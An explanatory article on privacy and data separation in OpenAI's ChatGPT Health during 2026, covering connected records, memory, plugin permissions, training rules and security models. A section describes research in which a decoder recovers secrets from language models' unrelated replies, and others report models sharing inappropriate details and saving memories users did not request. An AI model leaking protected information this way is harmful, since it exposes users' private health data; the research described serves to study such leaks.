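# Privacy and data separation in OpenAI's ChatGPT Health

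## ChatGPT Health and its privacy rules from January to December 2026

ChatGPT Health is the part of OpenAI's ChatGPT that lets people connect their medical records and fitness data and ask questions about them. OpenAI launched it for a small group of testers on 7 January 2026 and began opening it to users across the United States on 23 July. The January version was a separate space, and OpenAI kept anything users connected or discussed there out of ordinary chats and model training. OpenAI has since loosened both rules. ChatGPT can now use connected data in any chat if the user's permission setting allows it, and since 19 November OpenAI can also use conversations that refer to that data to improve its models if the user's settings allow it.

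Since July, OpenAI has mostly called the product "Health in ChatGPT", while much of the press still calls it "ChatGPT Health".

### What people connect and what they get back

Users can describe a symptom or upload a photo of a blood test in any ChatGPT chat. Health adds an ongoing connection to the services that already hold their health information. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the help page in force at the end of November 2026, lists the possible sources: the patient portals of supported US hospitals and clinics, the primary-care company One Medical, the lab-testing company Function Health, Apple Health on an iPhone, and Health Connect on an Android phone. The hospital portals include those that run on Epic and Oracle Health, two widely used brands of medical-record software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer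 health*.

Apple Health and Health Connect gather readings on the phone from other apps and devices, so data from a Garmin watch or an Oura ring reaches ChatGPT through them. Some scores that device makers calculate with their own formulas do not transfer.

Medical records and phone health data that a user has synced are called "connected data". Syncing puts a copy on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) lists medical records, lab and test results, prescriptions and vital signs as data the company collects, along with what people share in conversation about their symptoms, medicines and family history.

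Once the sync finishes, the user reviews a list of current conditions, medications and family history, which becomes a Health profile inside ChatGPT. ChatGPT cannot write to a provider's records or to the phone's health store, so correcting the profile does not change either. A Health tab in the sidebar shows charts, trends and synced records, but users can ask questions in any chat. For example, a user might ask how a new cholesterol result compares with earlier ones, or ask for restaurant suggestions and get ones that account for a recorded allergy. Typing "@Health" in a message signals that the user wants the connected data included. ChatGPT can also send updates unprompted, for instance when a new record arrives.

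*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) reports a story that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, told at the January press preview. Simo was in hospital with an infection after a kidney stone, and a junior doctor prescribed a standard antibiotic. She checked the drug against the medical history she had in ChatGPT, which warned that the antibiotic could reactivate a serious infection from years before. The story shows why someone might hand over a whole medical history and not just one lab result, though it is an executive's anecdote from a product launch, and the events came before Health existed. OpenAI says that Health supports medical care without replacing it, and that people should not use it for diagnosis or treatment.

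Health is a consumer product, open to logged-in users in the United States on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI sells separate versions of ChatGPT to hospitals and clinicians. The July launch was for people aged 18 and over, but the help page now explains how parents can switch Health off for a linked teenager's account, so it may no longer be limited to adults. OpenAI intends the connected version for a person's own records, and tells anyone looking into a relative's health to use a separate account or an isolated project.

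The January test was open to users in more countries than the relaunched product, which is available only to US users. Testers could come from any country where OpenAI offers ChatGPT, except Switzerland, the United Kingdom and countries in the European Economic Area, but the link to medical records worked only in the United States.

### How many people ask ChatGPT about their health

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the January announcement, reported that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week, based on an analysis of conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the weekly number at more than 300 million by 23 July, a rise of roughly 30 percent.

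Both figures count everyone who brings a health question to ChatGPT, whether or not they use Health. In January, almost none of those people had access to the new space. The figures measure the demand that OpenAI was building for, but they don't measure how many people have connected a medical record.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), released in the same month as the launch, also reports that about seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. That share is not much higher than the 63 percent expected if conversations were spread evenly around the clock, since 15 of every 24 hours fall outside clinic hours. The report also states that people in underserved rural areas of the United States send nearly 600,000 healthcare messages a week.

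Testers who had the separate Health space still held more than 70 percent of their health-related conversations outside it. OpenAI gave this as a reason for letting connected data into ordinary chats.

### Memory, plugins, training and encryption

A chat is a series of messages that ChatGPT keeps in the user's history until the user deletes it. A large general model, called a foundation model, writes the replies, and smaller models do narrower jobs such as safety filtering. Each time a user sends a message, ChatGPT sends the foundation model the conversation so far, along with any other text that might help, and the model uses this to write a reply. The model does not retain conversations, so when ChatGPT appears to remember something, the software has retrieved the information and supplied it to the model again.

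Memory does much of this fetching, and it comes in two forms. A saved memory is a short note, for example that the user is trying to sleep better because of an early work schedule. Users can read these notes in the settings and delete them one at a time. ChatGPT can also reference chat history, which means it consults past conversations directly, so there may be no note to delete. In *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the help page for the January design as it stood in June 2026, OpenAI told users to remove something Health was picking up from chat history by deleting the conversation it came from.

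Under the current rules, ChatGPT does not create memories directly from connected data, but it can create them from conversations that use the data. For example, if a user discusses a high blood-sugar reading from a synced lab report and mentions cutting out sugar because of it, ChatGPT can save that remark as a memory, though it does not save the reading directly from the report.

People who want to avoid this can turn memory off or use a temporary chat, which creates no memories unless the user later saves it to the history. They can also set up a project, a folder of related chats and files, and give it project-only memory. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), this setting prevents chats in the project from using outside memories and keeps information from the project out of the memory that other chats use.

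A plugin lets ChatGPT read from another service or act in it, such as an email account or a calendar. Since the July relaunch, Health has itself been a plugin, so users control access to medical records much as they do access to a calendar. Health has its own page in the plugin settings and four permission levels, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". ChatGPT can therefore have access to both a plugin that reads lab results and one that sends email. OpenAI says it runs extra checks before ChatGPT takes an action that could disclose health information through another plugin.

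To answer a question about a lab result, the model needs the result only while it writes the reply, and answering does not change the model. In training, OpenAI adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its output better matches a large body of examples. A conversation used as an example leaves some trace, usually a very faint one, in a model that serves everybody. Deleting the chat later does not undo the adjustment, so people who are comfortable with ChatGPT reading their records may still object to training on them.

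The "Improve the model for everyone" setting controls whether OpenAI trains on a user's chats. Since November, OpenAI has applied it both to conversations that refer to connected data and to derived content (text that ChatGPT produces from that data, such as a summary of a scan report). OpenAI still does not train its foundation models on the synced records themselves.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption in transit protects data moving between the user's device and OpenAI's servers from eavesdroppers on the network. Encryption at rest protects stored data from someone who obtains the disks but not the keys. OpenAI applies both to all ChatGPT conversations and says that connected data receives additional encryption protections, but it did not specify these in either announcement. These measures do not hide the data from OpenAI's own systems,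 which must process readable text for the model to answer questions about it.

### Four stages in one year

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 January | Health opens as a separate space for a small test group, with a waitlist; its contents stay out of ordinary chats. |
| 23 July | Health begins rolling out to all US adults on web and iOS; connected data becomes usable in any chat, with a permission prompt by default. |
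| 14 September | New connections get a new default: ChatGPT can use connected data without asking each time, except for sensitive actions. |
| 19 November | A revised privacy notice lets the model improvement setting govern conversations that refer to connected data; Health expands to Android, desktop and dots. |

In January, OpenAI expected ChatGPT Health to reach all users on web and iOS "in the coming weeks". The rollout took more than six months, and the waitlist was still open in June.

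ChatGPT Health reached new platforms gradually in November. OpenAI announced the expansion at the start of the month, but Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) still gave no release date on 17 November. The revised privacy notice is dated 19 November, and Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, cites OpenAI's release notes of the same day for the expansion. By 24 November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* that the Android version was available. At the end of the month, OpenAI still described Health as "rolling out" on Android, on desktop and in dots, so some eligible users may not have it yet.

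On 29 September, OpenAI introduced Dots, always-on agents that keep working on a goal between conversations. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and uses whichever apps the user has connected. Access depends on the subscription, and the first individual users were Pro subscribers aged 18 and over. This is new for Health because an agent can now draw on connected data while the user is doing something else.

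The change to the training rule was easier to miss than the Android news in that month's headlines. It was also recent, since an early-November version of the help page still included OpenAI's July promise not to train its foundation models on conversations that used connected data, whatever setting the user had chosen.

The January description of Health as a separate, sealed-off space is out of date but still circulates. The January announcement remains online with its original account of the separation, although OpenAI has added a note at the top saying that the page covers the launch and directing readers elsewhere for the current version. Journalists also repeated this description after the redesign. In July, after connected data had become usable in any chat, CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) presented Health as a dedicated space, and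 Sellers (2026), in *OpenAI relaunches Health in ChatGPT and making it avaiable for more folks*, used the word "compartmentalized".

Parts of the July announcement are also out of date. Its ask-first default stopped applying to new connections in September, and its promise about training on conversations lapsed in November. The day after the launch, Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, had warned that OpenAI could change its terms at any time, in remarks the group posted as *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026). The rules in force in December 2026 are in the privacy notice of 19 November and the current help page.

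The old design still exists in the Health Project, a folder that holds the earlier chats and uploaded files of people who used Health before the relaunch. Memories there remain confined to the project. OpenAI does not automatically move any of this material into the new Health tab.

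## Separate storage and one-way context in the January 2026 design

In the January 2026 design, Health could draw on a user's ordinary chats, but those chats could not draw on Health. This one-way restriction was OpenAI's main privacy promise at launch, so Health was only partly "separate" from the rest of ChatGPT.

### What Health kept apart and what it shared

| Part of ChatGPT | Treatment in the January design |
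|---|---|
| Conversations | Ordinary chats could not read Health conversations. |
| Files | Files that a user uploaded in Health were available only there. |
| Memories | Health had its own memories, which ordinary chats could not use. |
| Custom instructions | Instructions that a user wrote for Health applied only to Health chats. |
| Medical records and Apple Health | Users could connect them only in Health. |
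| Other apps | Each app needed fresh permission in Health, even if the user had already connected it to ordinary chats. |
| Account and login | One account and one login opened both sides. |
| Chat-history list | Health chats appeared in the same list as all other chats. |
| Share links | Users could share a Health conversation, as they could an ordinary one. |

Custom instructions are standing directions about how ChatGPT should reply. A tester could tell Health never to mention weight, for instance, without affecting replies in their work chats. Memory was divided less evenly, because Health could also use notes ChatGPT had saved from ordinary chats if the tester had saved memories switched on. Someone who had mentioned a recent move in an ordinary chat did not have to explain it again in Health.

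The shared parts matter most to people who share a home or a computer. Anyone who could open the account could open Health, because OpenAI described no separate password or PIN for it. OpenAI suggested multi-factor authentication, which adds a second check at login but doesn't protect Health on a device that is already logged in. ChatGPT usually titles a chat after its subject, so the title of a Health chat could reveal a good deal to someone who glances at the list.

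OpenAI's help page for this design listed six third-party apps available in Health at launch: the exercise service Peloton, the food diary MyFitnessPal, the lab-testing company Function, the grocery service Instacart, the trail guide AllTrails, and Weight Watchers. All six were off until the user turned them on. OpenAI required them to collect only the minimum data they needed, and it put apps through an extra security review before allowing them into Health. It gave no details of that review in the announcement or on the help page.

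Turning on an app allowed data to leave Health. The app could receive parts of the conversation relevant to the user's request, and relevant memories if memory was on. It could also receive the user's IP address, device and browser type, language and region settings, and approximate location. Disconnecting the app ended its access, but OpenAI did not promise that the app would delete the data it already had.

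### Separation by rule, by key and by organisation

A company can keep two sets of data apart in several ways, which protect against different things.

The simplest way to separate the data is a software rule. Both sets of data sit on the company's systems, and a program checks each request and lets Health chats, but not ordinary chats, fetch Health memories. This keeps the data from mixing in everyday use. The rule fails if the program has a bug, and the company can change the rule with an update.

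A separate encryption key adds a second barrier. The company encrypts the health data with a different key and gives that key only to the software that runs Health. If a bug lets an ordinary chat fetch a health file, or a thief copies the file without the key, the file is unreadable. The company can still read everything because it controls all the keys.

Separation by organisation means that another party holds the data, such as an independent company or a legally separate unit with its own staff. In medical research, an outside party sometimes holds the list that links patients' names to study codes. Researchers have to ask that party for the list, and it can refuse.

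OpenAI said the January design used "purpose-built encryption and isolation". "Isolation" could describe a software rule, and OpenAI described one when it explained which chats could access which memories. "Purpose-built encryption" suggests separate keys, but it could also mean an extra layer of encryption that uses the same keys as the rest of ChatGPT. The phrase doesn't suggest that separate organisations ran Health and the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI ran both, and b.well, which fetched medical records from hospitals, was a supplier with no role in enforcing the boundary between them.

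OpenAI did not disclose who held the encryption keys or whether an outside auditor had checked the separation. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared five health chatbots launched between January and March 2026, including OpenAI's. He wrote in *The health AI agent rush* that none of the five companies had published a detailed security architecture or submitted to independent verification. Carter Groome, who runs a healthcare cybersecurity consultancy, said in CyberScoop's *Your AI doctor doesn’t have to follow the same privacy rules* that it was not clear the companies' protections were more than company policy.

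Greenberg states in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health in US Sparking Privacy Concerns* that OpenAI holds the encryption keys, but gives no source. The statement is almost certainly right, because the January design was not end-to-end encrypted. In an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, the two people's phones hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages it carries. In ChatGPT, the user is writing to OpenAI's own model, which needs readable text.

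OpenAI's statements from around the launch also suggest that the company could read the data. Eight weeks earlier, in OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said its long-term roadmap included client-side encryption, in which the user's device scrambles messages with a key that the company does not have. Stuckey wrote that such features would help make conversations inaccessible to everyone else, "even OpenAI", which implies that OpenAI could read them at the time. The January announcement did not mention client-side encryption. According to Medical Economics' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health, directly linking patient portals to the AI chatbot* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged that a subpoena or court order could reach data in Health. Such an order would achieve little if OpenAI could not decrypt the data.

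Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, which Christakis cites in *New Study*, are stronger designs. They run AI requests on servers built so that the company operating them cannot read the contents. Christakis calls this constraint-based privacy, as opposed to privacy based on a promise. The main proposal in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) is a "sealed mode" for sensitive chats, which would combine such technical limits with bans on training and advertising, memory kept separate from other chats, strict retention limits and minimal human review. The January design had several of those features, but users had to take OpenAI's word for them.

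### The one-way flow as a security rule

OpenAI's rule let information pass from ordinary chats into Health but not back. Security researchers have studied one-way rules like this for decades. Health corresponded to the secret side of such a rule, and ordinary chats to the open side.

The US military needed a similar rule for computers that held documents at several levels of classification. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research organisation MITRE, formalised one for the US Air Force. Under their rule, a program may not read documents from a level above its own or write to a level below it. The second restriction, which is less obvious, guards against a program that an officer with clearance runs in good faith but that contains hidden code to copy secret files into an unclassified folder.

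OpenAI's rule included both restrictions. Ordinary chats could not read Health's files, conversations or memories, and Health's information and memories did not flow back to ordinary chats. Both rules also let the secret side (here, Health) read from the open side (ordinary chats).

A military document is classified by its contents, and a copy should carry the same marking. In ChatGPT, protection depended on where the user typed or uploaded something, so the same diagnosis was protected in Health but not in an ordinary chat.

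Noninterference, a condition that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed in 1982, is stricter. It requires that nothing done on the secret side changes what the open side shows. Write *O*(*s*, *p*) for everything the open side shows when the secret side holds *s* and the user enters *p* on the open side. Noninterference holds if

*O*(*s*, *p*) = *O*(*s*′, *p*)

for every possible *p* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s*′. A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so for ChatGPT the condition applies to the probability of each reply.

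Suppose two accounts have identical ordinary chats, but one has an HIV diagnosis in Health and the other has nothing there. If both users ask the same question in an ordinary chat, noninterference requires each possible reply to be as likely in one account as in the other, and everything else on the screen to match too. The January design did not meet that standard, because the first account's chat-history list contains a Health chat and the second account's does not. This difference would matter little to a user who lives alone, but it shows that noninterference requires much more than a ban on moving files and memories.

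The difference between the two standards is larger for language models than for filing systems, because a model's replies can reveal a secret without stating it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number, told them never to reveal it, and asked them to do unrelated tasks. None of the models revealed the number in 160 direct requests. The researchers then trained a decoder, usually a small language model, to guess the number from patterns in the replies to the unrelated tasks. In the best configurations, the decoder recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82 percent of cases. For four-digit numbers, it got 63 percent of the digits right with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, against 10 percent by chance, but did no better than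 chance with the smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

The attack works only if the attacker knows how long the number is and the model's instructions single out the number as something to protect. In a second experiment, closer to health data, the researchers trained a classifier to detect facts in a user's stored memories, such as a health condition, from Claude Opus 4.6's routine replies. It detected about 64 percent of the facts that were there and wrongly reported about 32 percent of those that were not. This is well above guessing but too unreliable to establish anything about one person from one reply.

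These leaks can only happen if the model has received the secret. In January, OpenAI said that ordinary chats could not access Health's contents. If the software worked that way, the model wrote ordinary replies without receiving the medical record, so those replies could not contain traces of it. This is much safer than giving the model the record and instructing it not to reveal the contents. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes the same order for AI agents that deal with several audiences, with the system deciding what each audience may receive before anything reaches the model.

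### Contextual integrity

The military rule and noninterference both sort information by where it may go, but neither distinguishes a use of health information that the person would welcome from one that would upset them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a way to make this distinction in "Privacy as Contextual Integrity", a 2004 article in the *Washington Law Review*. People give information in settings such as a clinic, a bank or a friendship, and each setting has norms about who should learn what. On her account, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting where the person gave it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) contrasts her account with a simple division into public and private.

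In later work, Nissenbaum described a flow of information by the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor who tells a pharmacist about a patient's depression so that the pharmacist can check for drug interactions follows the norms of medicine, but telling the patient's employer the same fact breaches them.

Researchers have built tests of chatbot memory on this idea. CIMemories, one such test, gives a model an invented user's profile and a task such as applying for a bank loan. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) cites sharing medical history in a loan application as an example of a violation. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* reports that some leading models shared inappropriate details at rates of up to 69 percent.

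Contextual integrity is harder to apply to ChatGPT than to a clinic because people have not settled on norms for talking to a chatbot. The same user may treat it as a doctor and later as a secretary. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites research showing that most users neither understand company policies nor trust companies to use their data responsibly, so those policies do little to settle the norms. Still, few people would object if ChatGPT remembered their nut allergy when they asked for a restaurant. The January rule blocked that flow if the allergy was recorded only in Health, but allowed others that are much harder to defend.

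### Hard cases

Suppose a tester mentioned a new diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in an ordinary chat while asking for dinner ideas. Because the diagnosis came up outside Health, ChatGPT could save it as an ordinary memory and use it both in Health and in later ordinary chats. ChatGPT might offer to continue the conversation in Health, but OpenAI did not explain what would happen to the messages already sent. If the tester later connected medical records with the same diagnosis, it would be stored both inside and outside Health. An ordinary chat that then brought up diabetes would not necessarily have broken any rule, but the tester could not tell whether the mention came from the old message or from the records. Contextual integrity is a more useful test here because it would allow a mention of diabetes in a conversation about dinner but not in a cover letter, whereas the January rule allowed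 both.

Users could still move information out of Health by copying text. A tester might paste Health's summary of a scan into an ordinary chat and ask for help with an email to a manager about time off. ChatGPT could then remember the summary like any other message and bring up the scan months later in a draft of a performance review, which the tester probably would not expect. OpenAI described no label that would stay with the copied text. Strictly speaking, this does not violate noninterference, which compares what the open side shows for the same input, because the pasted text is a new input. Some military workstations controlled the clipboard and could block a paste from a secret window into an unclassified one. A warning in ChatGPT could have served a similar purpose.

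Apps raised a different problem because they sent information outside OpenAI. A tester with kidney disease might turn on Instacart in Health and ask for a week of low-potassium groceries. Instacart would need the list of foods, but it could also receive other relevant parts of the conversation. If those explained why the tester avoids potassium, the company would learn a diagnosis. This would be within OpenAI's rule, because the tester agreed to the connection and nothing flowed into ordinary chats. Whether it fits the norms of grocery shopping depends on how much Instacart receives, since shoppers normally share a list of foods but not a sentence about failing kidneys. Leaving out that sentence may not be enough if the hidden patterns that Fairoze and colleagues found also appear in the requests a model writes to apps.

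The app could also bring health information back into ordinary chats. If the same tester had connected Instacart there too, and Instacart let ChatGPT look up past orders, those orders could reveal the low-potassium diet in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's rule covered Health's own files, conversations and memories, but the order history belonged to Instacart. OpenAI did not say in the announcement or on the help page whether it had prevented this.

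The hardest case for a one-way rule is a pregnancy the user has never mentioned, because the information moves in the permitted direction. A user might ask in ordinary chats about nausea remedies, then folic acid, and later the width of a crib. If they then ask in Health whether a painkiller is safe, ChatGPT could use those chats to warn about taking it during pregnancy. Neither the military rule nor noninterference forbids this. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) is a benchmark for such secrets, which nobody has stated but a model can infer from separate sessions.

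Contextual integrity does not settle in advance whether the pregnancy warning is appropriate. The warning could prevent harm, and a good pharmacist would also ask about pregnancy, but it could be wrong or reach someone who has just had a miscarriage. The user shared each detail for a small practical purpose and never agreed to have ChatGPT combine them into a medical conclusion. A better design might have had ChatGPT ask whether the user was pregnant before assuming it. Users could turn memory off, but OpenAI described no setting that stopped ordinary chats from informing Health and left the rest of memory on. The separation also did not guarantee that the inference would stay in Health, because the clues were all in ordinary chats, where ChatGPT could draw the same conclusion.

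### The case for the separation, and the demand that it be airtight

Some people wanted a separate space mainly to keep health questions apart from their other chats, rather than for protection from attackers or courts. Yana Welinder, head of AI at the software company Amplitude, had been using ChatGPT constantly for her own and her family's health questions. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* quotes a post in which she wrote that the only downside was having those questions mixed in with her heavy use of ChatGPT for other things. She had tried projects, which "helped a bit", but she wanted a dedicated space.

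The January rule was also easy to understand. A user who put a psychiatric diagnosis only in Health could share a screen at work and ask ChatGPT for help with a presentation, confident that the diagnosis would not appear in the reply. This required no permission prompt. Other companies also chose separation. All five products that Christakis compared stored health conversations separately from ordinary chat.

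A stronger argument is that language models are bad at telling when a stored memory is relevant. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a user's stored memories covered several areas of life, including some unrelated to the question. For the median model, unrelated memories intruded on the answer in 53 percent of cases. The researchers searched for cases that would make models fail, so the failure rate in everyday use should be lower. The result still favours keeping health data out of ordinary chats altogether, because a model cannot use data it never received.

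The same study is evidence against the flow that OpenAI left open, from ordinary chats into Health. Some of the worst failures that Pulipaka and colleagues found occurred when memories about education and formative experiences intruded on answers to health questions. A one-way rule doesn't prevent these failures, because it allows that flow. Full separation would have prevented them, but Health would then have missed useful facts from ordinary chats, such as a new job with night shifts.

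Christakis objects that the new products protected the wrong conversations. Hundreds of millions of people already discuss their health in ordinary chats, and he argues that none of the five companies protected those chats. The criticism is slightly too broad for ChatGPT Health, since testers could use the separate space without connecting any records. But they had to get through the waitlist and then remember to use the space, and most of their health conversations took place elsewhere.

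Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* (2026) quotes a statement from Andrew Crawford, a senior lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group. He said the separation between health data and the memories ChatGPT takes from other conversations had to be "airtight". He saw reason to doubt that it would stay that way, because AI companies were promoting personalisation as a selling point and OpenAI was exploring advertising. Both give a company reasons to make wider use of what it knows about a person.

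OpenAI said Health information and memories "never" flowed back into ordinary chats, which was close to what Crawford asked for, at least in the direction that worried him. Users had little means of checking this. A tester could enter an invented rare allergy only in Health and would expose a leak if it appeared in ordinary chats. Not seeing it would prove much less, because the system might leak only occasionally, and the allergy could influence a reply without being mentioned. An outside audit of the software and its keys would have been better evidence, but OpenAI did not publish one.

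An airtight separation also has to last. OpenAI set this one by company policy and replaced it 197 days after announcing it.

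## Permission instead of separation since July 2026

On 23 July 2026, OpenAI stopped keeping connected data in a separate space and let a permission setting control its use in every chat. Engadget's *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records* described the change as a move from a separate portal to a version that can refer to health data in any conversation.

### Why OpenAI dropped the separate space

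OpenAI said it made the change because health questions tended to come up in the middle of other conversations, for example when someone planning meals wanted ChatGPT to account for an allergy. Testers held more than 70 percent of their health-related conversations outside the Health space, and OpenAI wrote that moving there "added an unnecessary step".

This is good evidence that a separate space protected only a minority of what testers told ChatGPT about their health. It is hard to conclude much more from the number, because OpenAI did not publish how many testers there were, what period the number covered or how it decided that a conversation was health-related. A request for a high-protein recipe, for example, might count under a broad definition but not a narrow one.

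The testers had also signed up through a waitlist, so they were probably more interested in Health than the average user, which makes their low use of it more striking. But people who join waitlists may also be heavy users of ordinary ChatGPT, with more chances to ask about their health there. Since the figure counts conversations, not people, a few very active testers could account for much of it. Health also ran only on the web and iOS at the time, so in the Android app, people could only ask health questions outside Health.

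It is also unclear from the number why people stayed outside the space. Some may have forgotten it existed, while others may have deliberately kept a question away from their records. Many of the questions, such as how long a cold lasts, probably didn't need records.

The figure supports OpenAI's claim that the separate space was inconvenient, but it doesn't show that the redesign was the only remedy. OpenAI could instead have made it easier to move a conversation into Health, or let users pick a few facts for use everywhere. The allergy example needs only one line of a medical record, but the redesign also made medications, lab results, recent visits, sleep and activity available.

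One argument for the broader access is that people can't always predict which fact will matter. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), OpenAI's Christina Wadsworth Kaplan described asking ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. This is a single anecdote from an OpenAI employee, but a user who had to choose in advance which results to share might well have left out the relevant ones.

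### How connected data reaches a chat

The current process has five steps:

1. The user connects an account and syncs it. With Apple Health or Health Connect, the user also chooses which categories of data to share. Syncing takes a few minutes, or longer for a large history.
2. The user sends a message in any chat, and ChatGPT judges whether connected data would help with the reply.
3. ChatGPT applies the user's Health permission setting, which determines whether it must ask before reading the data.
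4. If the setting or the user allows it, the model receives the relevant data along with the conversation and writes a reply.
5. The reply stays in the chat history, where memory may draw on the conversation later.

The second step is the biggest departure from the January design, which blocked every ordinary chat from using health data, so ChatGPT didn't have to judge what a conversation was about. Now it has to recognise that a cholesterol result is relevant when answering a question about breakfast but not when writing a cover letter. OpenAI does not explain on the help page how ChatGPT makes that judgement.

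Typing "@Health" makes ChatGPT more likely to use the Health data but does not guarantee it. The help page lists no command for keeping Health out of a single message. To do that, users have to refuse a permission prompt, change the setting or use a temporary chat without personalisation.

ChatGPT can send proactive updates without a message from the user. New records or a trend in the phone's health data can trigger them, and the privacy notice lists them among OpenAI's uses of the data. A user waiting for a biopsy result could therefore hear about it from ChatGPT before speaking to a doctor. This may be welcome or very unwelcome, and the user will not have chosen when to find out.

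### From asking each time to asking rarely

In July, ChatGPT asked for permission by default before it used connected data in a reply. The prompt let the user allow access once or always, and choosing "always" turned off later prompts.

Health now uses the same four permission levels as other plugins. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* defines them as follows:

| Setting | Reading connected data | Acting in another service |
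|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks first. | ChatGPT asks first. |
| Allow read actions | ChatGPT reads without asking. | ChatGPT asks before making changes. |
| Allow low-risk actions | ChatGPT reads without asking. | ChatGPT goes ahead with low-risk actions. It may ask about riskier ones or refuse them. |
| Allow all actions | ChatGPT reads without asking. | ChatGPT takes supported actions without further approval prompts. OpenAI labels this an elevated risk. |

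Only the "Always ask" level keeps the July prompt. The other three differ in what ChatGPT may do in other services, which matters less for Health because ChatGPT cannot change a provider's records.

On 14 September, OpenAI changed the default for new Health connections. They now use the user's general plugin setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it. With that setting, ChatGPT can use a lab result whenever it seems relevant and asks permission only for sensitive actions, such as emailing someone a training plan based on the data.

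A permission setting chosen with one service in mind can therefore carry over to a very different one. If someone set all plugins to "Always ask" because they were worried about their email, their medical records get the same protection. The looser default applies to anyone who never thought about plugin permissions.

OpenAI announced the change only for new connections, and the early-November help page repeated that limit. The current page no longer includes the limit and states that ChatGPT defaults to the general setting. People who connected their records during the summer should probably check which setting they have.

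### Does a majority justify the default?

OpenAI gave a figure for this change too, saying that more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking each time. This September figure is a share of users of the new design and measures how they set a permission, whereas the July figure is a share of conversations and measures where testers of the old design talked about health. A person could ask every health question in ordinary chats and still want ChatGPT to ask before opening their records.

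The default was to ask, and more than 70 percent of users had moved away from it within 53 days of the launch. Most people leave defaults alone, so this September figure is better evidence for a default than a large majority for an existing one, which often means little.

OpenAI can also point out that connecting records is still voluntary. The new default doesn't add anyone's medical history to ChatGPT, and a person who signs in to a hospital portal and completes the consent steps presumably wants ChatGPT to use the data. Frequent prompts also have a drawback, because people who see the same question every day learn to approve it without reading it.

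But a default should also take account of how much each kind of mistake costs. Let *c* be the cost of starting with prompts for a person who doesn't want them, and *d* the cost of starting without prompts for a person who does. If 70 percent of users don't want prompts and 30 percent do, dropping the prompts lowers the total cost only if

0.7*c* > 0.3*d*, or *d* < 2.3*c*.

Under the July design, *c* was very small because one tap on "always" ended the prompts for good. Under the September design, someone who wants to be asked has to find the setting under Settings > Plugins > Health, and may not learn that it exists until an old psychiatric diagnosis has turned up in the wrong conversation. This is probably a greater burden than 2.3 taps. The calculation is crude, since some of the 30 percent may not have got round to choosing, but even a much larger majority would not obviously change the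 answer.

The majority were also early users of a new health product, who are probably more comfortable with sharing than those who join later. They saw the prompt while waiting for an answer, and choosing "always" was the quickest way to avoid another interruption. At the time, OpenAI still promised not to train on conversations that used the data, a promise it withdrew in November.

OpenAI could have asked every new user to choose a setting during setup, with neither option selected in advance. This would have taken each person one tap, and OpenAI would not have had to guess their preference from other people's choices.

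### What memory can take from a Health conversation

The permission setting does not govern memory. Under the separate rule described earlier, ChatGPT can create memories from conversations that use connected data, but not "directly" from the data itself.

The word "directly" does not rule out memories created indirectly from the record. A conversation includes ChatGPT's replies as well as what the user types, and a reply about a blood test will often quote the result. Neither the help page nor the privacy notice excludes those replies as a source of memories, so ChatGPT could quote a number from the record in a reply and then save it to memory from that reply.

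OpenAI used to describe a more cautious approach. When it announced memory in February 2024, it told Axios that it had steered ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user explicitly asked. A help page about ChatGPT's yearly recap contains a similar assurance. OpenAI's current memory page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, instead warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

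An audit of real accounts suggests that the older assurance was often not kept. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, collected ChatGPT histories from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 of them. To see whether users had asked for these memories, they searched the preceding messages for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, allowing for typing errors. They found such a request for fewer than 5 percent of the entries.

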